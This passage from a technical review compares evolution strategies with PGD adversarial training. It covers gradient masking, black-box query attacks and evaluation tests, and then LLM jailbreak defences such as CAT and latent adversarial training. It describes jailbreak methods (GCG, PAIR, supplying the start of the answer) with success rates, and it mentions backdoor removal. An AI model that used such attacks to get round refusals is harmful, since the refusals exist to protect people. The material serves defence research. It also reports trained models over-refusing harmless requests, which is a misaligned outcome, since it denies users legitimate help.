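Without adversarial training, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD by about 51 points, but raised accuracy after the full set of AutoAttack attacks by only 0.4 points. The AutoAttack figures appear to be cumulative, since AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The last row would then give the robust accuracy.

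The two kinds of test may not use the same budget. Zou and colleagues give the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without naming the norm, and the figures look much more like an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 7/255 than an $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0. But the other tests lead to the same conclusion. The advantage was only 2.4 points under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, and adversarial examples copied from an ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. This black-box attack therefore did far better than white-box PGD, which is one of the warning signs.

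The network's accuracy also fell suspiciously little under larger budgets. When the $\ell_2$ budget rose from 0.5 to 2.0, its accuracy fell from 71.17% to 69.05%, while the ordinary network's fell from 53.86% to 17.59%. The budget of 7.0 is 14 times the usual one and lets an attacker change every pixel value by an average of about 32 levels out of 255. No CIFAR-10 network should classify most images correctly under an effective attack of that size.

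The $\ell_2$ attack seems to be weak even against some ordinary networks. One with 18 layers kept 46.08% accuracy at the budget of 7.0, and Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations in deeper networks. But Zhang, He and colleagues tested an Adam-trained 18-layer network with AutoAttack, and it kept only 13.9% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget about 56 times smaller. A failure of PGD is a much more likely explanation for the 46.08% than real robustness.

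Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find, not that it removes them. They attribute the difficulty to input gradients that are smaller and keep changing direction. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network. Small gradients are a doubtful explanation, since $\ell_2$ PGD divides each gradient by its length before taking a step, unless the gradient is so close to zero that the software can't rescale it reliably. Gradients that small would fit the nearly constant accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD and the success of $\ell_\infty$ PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs. But very small gradients usually come from extreme confidence, and the reinforcement-learning network was less confident on average.

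They also see a practical benefit in forcing attackers to use something more sophisticated than standard PGD. This is a weak defence, because copying adversarial examples from an ordinary network takes little sophistication. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model isn't more robust just because an attack takes longer to succeed.

The combination with adversarial training is more interesting because it kept an advantage of about 13 points under AutoAttack. Some of its resistance to PGD is masking, since its accuracy was 48.63% under $\ell_2$ PGD but only 22.56% on adversarial examples generated on the adversarially trained ordinary network. The baseline is also weak, because both adversarially trained networks used FGSM with a budget of only 3/255. In 2017, PGD training gave a standard residual network 43.7% at 8/255, more than the 38.49% here, although the architectures differ.

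Reinforcement learning also took 2,000 epochs instead of 100, or about 300 minutes instead of 20, which is a larger increase than 7-step PGD training requires. On CIFAR-100, the combination's advantage shrank to 1.2 points by the end of AutoAttack, and reinforcement learning alone did slightly worse than ordinary training.

A different training signal can mask gradients by accident, even in a network where every layer is standard. An evolution strategy that scores only the number of correct answers runs this risk. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, so this kind of training does nothing to limit confidence. If the network becomes extremely confident, its input gradients can round to zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss would then make it look robust.

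### Attacking with an evolution strategy

An attacker also doesn't need access to the model's gradients. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) took the evolution strategy that Salimans and colleagues had used for training and applied it to the image. They added noise to the pixels instead of the weights to estimate the input gradient, which PGD then used in place of the real one.

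They attacked an ImageNet classifier with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. For each image they chose a wrong class at random, and counted only that answer as a success:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the classifier gives no probabilities, the attack measures how often the answer stays the same under random noise, which turns a yes-or-no result into a graded score. An evolution strategy can train on accuracy for the same reason. At \$2.40 per 1,000 queries, which one commercial image service charged at the time, the median attack would cost about \$28 with full probabilities and \$6,500 with labels only. An attacker who has a copy of the model pays only for computing time.

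Later attacks needed fewer queries. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, tried several evolution strategies and applied a single change to each square tile of the image, so there were fewer numbers to search over. Against the same type of classifier, their attack succeeded 99.2% of the time when any wrong answer counted, with an average of 630 queries. When it had to produce a chosen class, it succeeded every time, with an average of 6,662 queries.

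The attacker's search is easier than the trainer's because an image has fewer values than a network has weights. By the earlier formula, the cosine between a 30-copy estimate and the true gradient is about 0.1 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, nearly 60 times the 0.0017 for ten million weights. Removing every derivative from a model therefore slows attacks but doesn't prevent them.

### An earlier proposal to drop PGD training

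In 2018, Zheng and colleagues asked whether PGD training was necessary and answered "Probably No". They replaced it with the near-rounding input layer mentioned earlier and random noise on the training images. For CIFAR-10, the layer had three output levels, and the noise covered twice the attack budget. Training took 9 hours instead of more than 3 days on CIFAR-10, and 5 minutes instead of about 2 hours on MNIST.

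The rounding layer makes input gradients almost zero nearly everywhere. This was a reason to expect robustness, since PGD training roughly penalises large input gradients, but a small gradient at a point only shows that very small changes there have little effect. The layer's output jumps from one value to the next within a fraction of one pixel level out of 255. One full pixel level away from a jump, the layer's derivative is already about $e^{-100}$ times its scale, which is practically zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to eight levels, so many pixels can cross a jump that is undetectable from the gradient.

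Zheng and colleagues acknowledged the masking and tested for it with an attack they called BPDA. Under this attack, their CIFAR-10 network kept 34.43% accuracy, compared with 46.62% for a PGD-trained network. On MNIST, their network's accuracy fell from 98.49% under PGD to 87.32% under BPDA, about 5 points below a PGD-trained network's. On ImageNet, it fell from 32.6% to 22.6%.

Even those lower figures are probably too high, because the attack that produced them removed the rounding layer and built adversarial examples on the rest of the network. Athalye and colleagues keep the layer in the forward pass and replace it only in the backward pass. They found that replacing it in both passes was far less effective or didn't work at all. They saw this with two defences, including thermometer encoding, which also reduces pixels to a few levels.

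Later research on related networks gives more reason for doubt. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) found that ordinary quantised networks, which store their numbers at low precision, are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than full-precision ones. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) reports that FGSM and PGD underperform on such networks, but that nearly every attack succeeds once the attacker rescales the network's outputs to restore a usable gradient. Both papers study low precision inside the network instead of rounding at the input, so neither directly tests the 2018 proposal.

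### Tests for a model trained by an evolution strategy

A claim that an evolution strategy has produced a robust model should come with a precise threat model, including the norm and budget, and with public weights and code. The model should then go through these tests:

1. Run PGD with the model's real input gradients, using more than one loss function and enough steps that the loss stops rising. Then run AutoAttack.
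2. If the model contains rounding or similar steps, use a smooth approximation in the backward pass only. If it makes random choices, average the gradient over many of them.
3. Build adversarial examples on ordinary and PGD-trained networks with the same architecture, and try them on the model.
4. Attack the model using only its outputs, for example with an evolution strategy or Square Attack. If this or the copied examples from test 3 do better than the white-box attacks, fix the white-box attacks and repeat them.
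5. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If it levels off first, the attack is failing.
6. Try at least 100,000 random changes on each of a sample of images that survived the gradient attacks.
7. Count an image as correct only if it survives every attack, instead of reporting each attack's average separately.
8. Compare the result with PGD training on the same architecture and data, at the budget used in the test.

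A model that passes all of these checks still needs an attack designed for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that this part of the evaluation cannot be automated. For a model trained by an evolution strategy, one natural attempt is to make many copies with small noise added to the weights, average their input gradients, and follow that average. Training favours weights whose noisy copies behave similarly, so the average might point towards adversarial examples even where the gradient of the network without noise doesn't.

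## Can evolution strategies solve the min-max problem, and what have experiments shown?

An evolution strategy can in principle tackle the same min-max problem as PGD training, by scoring its perturbed copies of the network on attacked images. Experiments have shown evolution strategies solving min-max problems only with a handful of variables. There seems to be no published comparison between an image classifier made robust by an evolution strategy and a PGD-trained one. Most papers that combine evolution with adversarial training use evolution for something else, such as finding attacks or choosing the network's layers.

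### Weights, attack and architecture

Evolution can enter adversarial training in three places:

- **The weights.** An evolution strategy solves the outer problem, in place of the weight gradient.
- **The attack.** An evolution strategy solves the inner problem, in place of PGD, and the weights still learn by backpropagation.
- **The architecture.** An evolutionary search chooses the layers and connections, and backpropagation trains each candidate network.

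Researchers can use evolution strategies to evolve a network's weights, its architecture, or the attack it trains against. Only evolving the weights replaces the way the network learns in PGD training, and it still requires an attack, which can be PGD or a gradient-free search. Evolving the attack changes one component of adversarial training, and evolving the architecture changes neither the attack nor the learning rule.

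Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey evolutionary defences in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* and conclude that evolution rarely replaces the underlying learning method. These defences usually keep ordinary training and use evolution to choose, for example, which adversarial examples to include or how to configure PGD in each phase.

### An evolution strategy for both problems

Al-Dujaili, Srikant and colleagues (2018), in *On the Application of Danskin’s Theorem to Derivative-Free Minimax Optimization*, used evolution strategies for the inner and outer problems together. They wanted to minimise a worst-case loss $\max_y L(x, y)$ when they could compute values of $L$ but not its gradient. Here $x$ plays the part of the weights and $y$ the part of the attack. Their algorithm, Reckless, works as follows:

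1. Start from a random $x$ and $y$.
2. Hold $x$ fixed and search for the $y$ with the highest loss, using an evolution strategy with several restarts.
3. If this worst-case loss is the lowest so far, record $x$ as the best solution.
4. Hold $y$ fixed and move $x$ towards a lower loss with another evolution strategy.
5. If the latest move of $x$ is at 90 degrees or more to the one before, start again from a random point.
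6. Repeat from step 2 until the evaluations run out, and return the best recorded $x$.

The restarts in step 5 are there because alternating between $x$ and $y$ can go round in circles.

The justification is Danskin's theorem. With small perturbations, the expected update in step 4 follows the gradient at the worst $y$, so it should lower the worst-case loss. But Al-Dujaili and colleagues used the stronger version of the theorem from Mądry and colleagues, which fails when several attacks tie for worst, so their guarantee has the same gap. Like the guarantee for PGD training, it also assumes that the inner search finds the worst case.

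The experiments compared Reckless with minimax differential evolution and two coevolutionary algorithms, which maintain one population of solutions and another of tests and score each against the other. Each algorithm ran 60 times, with up to 100,000 evaluations, on six standard functions. The results were measured by regret, which is how much the returned solution's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss.

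The regret of Reckless, Al-Dujaili and colleagues' method, fell consistently with more evaluations, as did that of differential evolution. Differential evolution scaled badly as the number of variables grew, while Reckless scaled better. However, the only statistically significant difference was between Reckless and one of the coevolutionary algorithms, so the evidence that Reckless is better for high-dimensional problems is weak.

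The result was clearer on a practical problem, the design of a digital filter. The algorithm had to choose nine settings to minimise the largest error over one further variable. Reckless had a median regret of about $4 \times 10^{-13}$, compared with $6 \times 10^{-6}$ for the best competing algorithm.

Ten variables are far fewer than the millions in an image classifier. The main comparisons also used CMA-ES for both searches, which is impractical for a network that large. The scaling experiments allowed 10,000 evaluations per variable in $x$. At that rate, ten million weights would need $10^{11}$ evaluations. If each evaluation is a forward pass on a batch of 128 images, that is about 50,000 times the computation of 200 epochs of 7-step PGD training on CIFAR-10. But that limit was chosen for the benchmark, and a network might need far fewer evaluations per weight.

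### One attack for all copies, or one for each?

Step 4 scores every perturbed copy of $x$ against the same $y$. For a neural network, this means attacking the current network once and testing all the copies on the resulting images. The trainer could instead attack each copy separately and score it on its own worst case. The evolution strategy then estimates the gradient of the worst-case loss, averaged over nearby weights, without relying on Danskin's theorem.

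The earlier example of tied attacks shows why this matters. The two candidate attacks had losses of $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2$ and $\theta_1 - 2\theta_2$, up to a constant, and both weights were zero. Take $\sigma = 1$ and four copies:

| Perturbation | Loss under the first attack | Loss under the worse attack for that copy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 3 |
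| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| **Estimated gradient** | **(1, 2)** | **(1, 0)** |

The estimated gradient is the average of the perturbations, each multiplied by its loss. If all copies share the first attack, the result is $(1, 2)$, the same misleading gradient as in PGD training. With separate attacks, the result is $(1, 0)$, and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

Near-ties are probably common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks of almost equal height in the loss around each image. Handling them well is an advantage over plain PGD training, but a gradient method can get the same benefit by using several adversarial examples per image, as Latorre and colleagues do.

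Separate attacks also have a drawback, because the evolution strategy would then optimise for gradient masking as well as robustness. If one copy happens to have gradients that mislead PGD, it gets a good score, and the weights move towards it. PGD training gives no direct credit for making the attack fail, since the attacked images are fixed by the time the trainer computes the weight update. Catastrophic overfitting shows that gradient masking can arise even without direct credit for it.

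Sharing one attack removes the direct incentive but brings back the problem with ties. A trainer could also score each copy against several kinds of attack, including one that doesn't use gradients, but this would multiply the computation.

### Evolving rotations and shifts

The case for evolving the attack is strongest for rotations and shifts. The evidence that gradient attacks do poorly on these comes from a 2017 study by Engstrom and colleagues, which Barbany Mayor cites but does not repeat.

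Barbany Mayor used the simplest evolution strategy, with one parent and one offspring. It stores one transformation for each image, adds noise to it, and keeps the new version if the network performs at least as badly on it. The noise grows by half after each success and shrinks by about a tenth after each failure. During training, the search starts each epoch from the transformations stored in the previous epoch.

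The attacker could rotate an MNIST digit by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. The main alternative was random search, which tries several transformations and trains on the worst. As the final test, Barbany Mayor ran a grid search of 775 transformations per image:

| Search during training | Tries per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
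| None | 0 | 99.05% | 0.00% |
| Random | 10 | 98.91% | 87.16% |
| Evolution strategy | 10 | 98.88% | 86.24% |
| Evolution strategy | 20 | 98.96% | 87.05% |
| Evolution strategy | 50 | 98.92% | 90.08% |

All the searches worked, but with ten tries the evolution strategy did no better than random search. It did three points better with 50 tries, but there was no 50-try random search to compare it with, so the gain may come from trying more transformations rather than from evolution.

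The evolution strategy was weaker than random search as an attack on a finished network. Ten random tries reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 27.19%, while 100 steps of the evolution strategy left it at 37.87%. Barbany Mayor suggests that the most harmful transformations lie near the limits of the allowed range, which noise around a central starting point may not explore well. The evolution strategy also can't use information saved from earlier epochs when it attacks an image only once.

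Adding changes of scale and shear raises the number of parameters to six, and random search was clearly more reliable in this setting. Networks trained with ten random tries had 75.91% accuracy under a ten-try random attack. Those trained with the evolution strategy averaged 54.03% because one of the three training runs failed badly, while the other two reached 71.41%.

Networks trained with CMA-ES classified at most 34.48% of clean digits correctly, although the method should have suited this problem because it can learn which transformations are harmful in combination. Barbany Mayor thinks two updates per image were too few for its covariance matrix to settle.

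The data augmentation that did worse than ordinary training in these experiments consisted of mirror flips chosen before training, which the attacker wasn't allowed to use. Its result is therefore no evidence against random search.

### When "adversarial training" or "evolution" means something else

*EvoGrad* (Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial training among the applications of its optimiser, EvoGrad2. However, the experiment uses black-box attacks on already trained MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, and doesn't train a defence.

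EvoGrad2 learns to predict gradients by sampling values of the function it is minimising and fitting a small network whose predicted gradients explain the differences between those values. The fit gives more weight to samples in regions that CMA-ES identifies as promising, and it corrects for curvature. On a suite of synthetic test functions, EvoGrad2 solved 94.9% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for CMA-ES alone.

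In the attack experiment, both methods reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 2%. CMA-ES took 20 minutes and produced a mean squared pixel change of 0.05, while EvoGrad2 took 7 hours and produced a change of 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are typical changes of about 57 and 8 levels out of 255. Starting with CMA-ES and finishing with a simpler version of EvoGrad2 reached the same 0.001 in 3 hours. Kfir and colleagues therefore have evidence only about using evolution to attack classifiers, not to defend them.

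In *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, Dong and colleagues train a defence, but their evolution strategy only varies the internal features of examples that PGD has already found. It also uses PGD's intermediate steps to choose which directions to explore. The altered features needn't correspond to any image within the attack budget, so this search supplements PGD but can't replace it in solving the inner maximisation problem.

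In *GRAPE*, "evolution" refers to growing the network in stages during PGD training, and the weights are still updated with ordinary gradient steps. The full method of Ye and colleagues adds units where the network seems short of capacity. It reached 56.94% accuracy under 20-step PGD, with 21.4% fewer weights than the standard 18-layer network and nearly the same computation per image.

### Evolving the architecture

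Designing a network by evolutionary search does not by itself make it robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) attacked several CIFAR-10 networks designed by evolutionary searches that optimized for accuracy. Iterative attacks reduced most of them to below 0.25% accuracy under both the usual $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets. The exception was DENSER, which kept 18.10% accuracy under a 50-step $\ell_2$ attack with ten restarts. They did not test with AutoAttack, so DENSER's true robust accuracy may be lower.

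Robustness was part of the goal in a later search by the same researchers. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, evolved architectures for CIFAR-10 and trained every candidate on clean images by backpropagation. In each generation, the search made four altered versions of the current best design. It scored them by combining clean accuracy $C$ with accuracy under FGSM, $A$:

$$F = \frac{17\,C A}{C + 16A}$$

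This formula gives more weight to clean accuracy. The winning design had $C = 87.49\%$ and $A = 33.25\%$ during the search, which gives a score of 0.798. Across five runs, the search evaluated 2,000 candidates, with a default training time of 10 minutes each and a maximum of 30. Without early stopping, training them all would take at least 330 hours.

Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM partly because it is fast. They also expected stronger attacks to reduce every candidate's accuracy almost to zero, which would leave the search with no basis for choosing among candidates. An evolution strategy that trains weights from scratch on attacked images could have the same problem if it counts only correct answers, though a graded loss would help.

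After the search, they trained the winner for longer and compared it with NSGA-Net, the existing design that had served as its starting point:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERO-Net, clean images | 93.47% | 47.88% | 0.13% | – |
| NSGA-Net, clean images | 95.55% | 39.73% | 0.00% | – |
| NERO-Net, 7-step PGD training | 84.08% | 60.09% | 44.69% | 40.40% |
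| NSGA-Net, 7-step PGD training | 84.89% | 64.93% | 50.75% | 47.13% |

The attacks used the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The accuracies under attack count only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, so they are higher than the robust accuracies on RobustBench. The abstract presents the 40% under AutoAttack as an overall accuracy, but the accuracy over all test images is 33.96%, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net.

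The search improved accuracy under FGSM, the attack used for scoring, but hardly changed accuracy under PGD. Selection favors designs that score well, so scoring with a weak attack gives little protection against a strong one. PGD training was still necessary, and after that training the evolved design was less robust than the design it started from. Valentim and colleagues point out that NERO-Net has about eight times as many weights as NSGA-Net and may need different training settings.

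The new design did have an advantage against $\ell_2$ attacks, which neither the search nor the training had used. After PGD training, it kept 70.98% accuracy under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, compared with 60.79% for NSGA-Net. This result may be useful to network designers, but it is not evidence about training weights with an evolution strategy.

### The missing comparison

Settling the matter would require training the same architecture on the same data twice, once with an evolution strategy on attacked images and once with PGD training, and testing both models with AutoAttack. No such comparison has been found, for image classifiers or for control policies. One could exist under an unfamiliar name, but the survey by Dong and colleagues also suggests that there is none.

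The survey's table of representative defences includes two methods that train a network's weights with an evolution strategy. Both train control policies, which choose a system's actions, and aim for safety more broadly than resistance to adversarial examples. SNES rewards a policy for performing well and for satisfying safety constraints with high confidence. SMC-ES simulates many scenarios and scores each policy partly on its worst-case reward, so it is more similar to adversarial training. The survey mentions no comparison of either method with PGD training.

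There is evidence that evolution strategies can train policies for worst-case performance and solve small min-max problems. It is not yet known whether they can make an image classifier as robust as PGD training does.

### The cost of one update

The cost of an update is easier to compare. Count a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two. A 7-step PGD attack then costs 21 units per image, and the weight update brings the total to 24. An evolution strategy spends one unit on scoring each copy, plus whatever it spends on attacks:

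| Method | 30 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, clean images | 30 | 1,000 |
| Evolution strategy, one 7-step attack for all copies | 51 | 1,021 |
| Evolution strategy, a 7-step attack on each copy | 660 | 22,000 |

With 1,000 copies, the evolution strategy takes about 43 times as much computation as PGD training if the copies share an attack, and over 900 times as much if they don't. Leaving out the weight gradients during the attack reduces PGD training from 24 units to 17, the evolution strategy with a shared attack from 1,021 to 1,014, and the evolution strategy with separate attacks from 22,000 to 15,000, so the ratios stay similar.

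With 30 copies and a shared attack, the cost is only about twice that of PGD training. But the updates are also noisier, so training needs more of them. In the model of Dailey and colleagues, an update from $N$ copies achieves a fraction $N/(N+D)$ of the progress of an exact gradient step, where $D$ measures how many directions the loss curves in. For the same progress as PGD training, an evolution strategy with a shared attack therefore costs more by a factor of:

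$$\frac{(N + 21)(N + D)}{24N}$$

The factor is lowest when $N = \sqrt{21D}$. If $D$ is 100, the best choice is about 46 copies, which gives a factor of 9. If $D$ is 10,000, it is about 460 copies, which gives a factor of 456. The factor stays above 1 even if $D$ is 1. Nobody seems to have measured $D$ for adversarial training, and the model assumes small perturbations and noise-free scores, so these figures only show how quickly the factor can grow.

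Parallel hardware can make evolution strategies faster, though it doesn't reduce the total computation. The copies don't depend on one another, so with enough processors a trainer can score all 1,000 in the time of one forward pass. Low-rank perturbations, as in EGGROLL, also let a single processor run many copies nearly as fast as an unperturbed network. PGD's steps must run in sequence, so an update takes as long as 24 forward passes regardless of the number of processors.

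This would be a large advantage if the evolution strategy trained on clean images. But with a 7-step attack, it must also wait for PGD to finish, so the shortest time for an update is 22 forward passes instead of 24. Parallel hardware would help more if the attack could also run in parallel. For rotations and shifts, ten random tries were enough for useful training, and a trainer with enough processors could run all ten on all 1,000 copies at once. This would still take 10,000 units per image, compared with 13 for ordinary training on the worst of the ten.

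The saving in memory also depends on the attack. Backpropagation has to store intermediate results from every layer until the backward pass uses them, while an evolution strategy can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. That can let a trainer fit a larger network or batch on the same processor. But a PGD attack also runs backpropagation through the network, so it has to store some of those results. An attack without gradients preserves the saving, but it typically needs hundreds of forward passes or more per image to find pixel changes that work, before the trainer scores any copies of the network.

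## Do these arguments hold for large language models?

Someone attacking a language model usually looks for a jailbreak, a wording that gets the model to answer a harmful request its developer trained it to refuse. PGD can't search over wordings, so researchers run it on the numbers that represent the text inside the model. Training against these attacks makes many jailbreaks fail and takes fairly little computation, but it can make the model much less useful.

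Researchers have also used zeroth-order methods in safety training, but only to protect refusals from noise in the model itself. Fine-tuning with an evolution strategy has a side effect that might weaken refusals.

### Why PGD can't search over text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD changes an input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and there are no small steps between one token and another. Trying every possibility isn't feasible either, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a request.

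Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, uses gradients to choose candidate token swaps and then tests many of them. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single GCG attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. The paper credits R2D2, a 2024 method that trains on GCG prompts, as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks. Even with a shortened attack, R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each adversarial prompt.

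Text also has no natural perturbation budget, because a request can keep its meaning after an attacker has replaced every word. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that adversarial training generalises poorly for this reason. Small datasets can't cover the variety of harmful language, so simple rephrasing or translation still works against trained models. The paper proposes using a generative model to produce more varied training prompts.

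### Running PGD on token embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can change gradually. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), runs PGD on these embeddings. For a harmful request $x$ with embeddings $E(x)$, it looks for a change $\delta$ that makes a particular harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta^t)\right)$$

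The change to each token's embedding has to stay within an $\ell_2$ budget, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. After ten steps, the trainer updates the weights to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first expectation rewards a refusal $y$ and penalises the harmful answer. The second trains the model on ordinary requests $x'$ with good answers $y'$, because otherwise it might learn to refuse everything.

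*MixAT* (2025) notes that the altered embeddings generally match no real tokens, so no user could type them. Training on them still helped against text attacks. In one comparison, PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 40% of the time against an R2D2-trained model and 10% of the time against a CAT-trained one. A variant called CAPO keeps the model close to its original behaviour instead of training on ordinary requests. In a test with 40 harmful requests, it stopped every attack on one small model. PAIR still often succeeded against two of the CAT-trained models.

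The same fine-tuning without the attacks added no robustness. A single attack step gave about as much robustness as ten but left the model slightly less useful.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their p-value is consistent with a sample of only four models.

R2D2 took about 166 million forward and backward passes in total, roughly 300 times as many as CAPO and 700 times as many as CAT.

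Training also made the models' refusals depend partly on how a request was worded. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the R2D2-trained model refused even "Tell me a story". Politely worded requests often got an answer, even when they were harmful. Common benchmarks miss this problem because they don't present questions in a chat format.

### Running PGD on internal activations

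Latent adversarial training attacks a model's activations, the values that one layer passes to the next, instead of its input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use PGD to attack four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own $\ell_2$ budget, and change only the activations at the positions of the prompt. They expected attacking activations to work better than changing the input because deeper layers represent more abstract features.

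They compared ordinary refusal training with a version that adds PGD on both embeddings and activations. For Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the attacks succeeded this often:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With PGD on embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
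| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example dialogues | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The combined method lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it at 63.9%. It took nine times the computation of refusal training, compared with 6,558 times for R2D2. The effects of the activation attacks and the embedding attacks can't be separated from the table, but on the older Llama-2-7B, training against both made the model more robust on average than training against embedding attacks alone.

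The activation attacks may be most useful when the trainer doesn't know which input causes the bad behaviour. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial training on prompts could strengthen a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues report that activation attacks helped remove backdoors when the trainer didn't know the trigger. They also jailbroke their own Llama-3 models by hand, so the low figures in the table don't cover every prompt an attacker might write.

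### A retest in 2026

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, retested CAT on six models with six attacks. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model. These are their results before and after CAT for two of the attacks:

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Preferred to reference |
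|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

The loss of usefulness is now a bigger problem for CAT than computation, which took less than 17 minutes per model. After CAT, Mistral-7B was much harder to jailbreak, but its answers went from nearly always beating the reference model's to usually losing to them.

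Fu and Wang also tried to explain why attacks on embeddings help against attacks on text. They analysed a simplified transformer that does linear regression from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper limit on its error under attack. The main term of this limit is proportional to:

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the embedding budget during training, the $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. A larger budget lowers the limit, but the limit also includes a constant term. The result suggests why embedding attacks can help, but it doesn't predict how much they help a real language model. It also doesn't account for the loss of usefulness that larger budgets caused in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments.

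The formula suggests that very uneven stretching is harmful, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for it. The penalty raised Vicuna's preference score from 36.7% to 65.1% and reduced its robustness only slightly, but it lowered Llama-3.1's score from 45.7% to 29.7%.

### How much do developers rely on such training?

All these experiments used open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They don't show whether developers train their largest commercial models this way, or how much those models depend on other safeguards, such as separate classifiers that screen requests and answers.

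Descriptions of the field give only indirect evidence about how much developers use adversarial training. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) credited developers' progress against harmful behaviour partly to it. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safety training as fine-tuning on good answers or on people's preferences between answers. Neither method requires an attack during training, though a developer can include jailbreak prompts in the data. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that PGD-style training is as central to language models as it is to robust image classification.

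### Zeroth-order refinement of refusals

*Aligned but Fragile* uses zeroth-order optimisation for safety training, but it protects against a different threat from jailbreaks. Refusals can weaken when someone quantises a model (stores it at lower precision) or adds noise to its weights or activations. Liu and colleagues train the model to keep refusing after such changes. Their method has three stages:

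1. Fine-tune the model on safety data with 100 ordinary gradient updates.
2. Add noise to one layer at a time, and separately quantise it, to see which layers raise the safety loss most when disturbed.
3. Apply ten two-point zeroth-order updates to the three or four most sensitive layers.

The zeroth-order updates work like MeZO's, with a random weight change $\beta v$. Liu and colleagues found that zeroth-order updates couldn't replace the gradient stage because they converged more slowly and less reliably.

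They define a model's fragility as the average increase in its safety loss $f$ when someone adds noise of size $\rho$ to its weights:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_v\left[f(\theta+\rho v)\right] - f(\theta)$$

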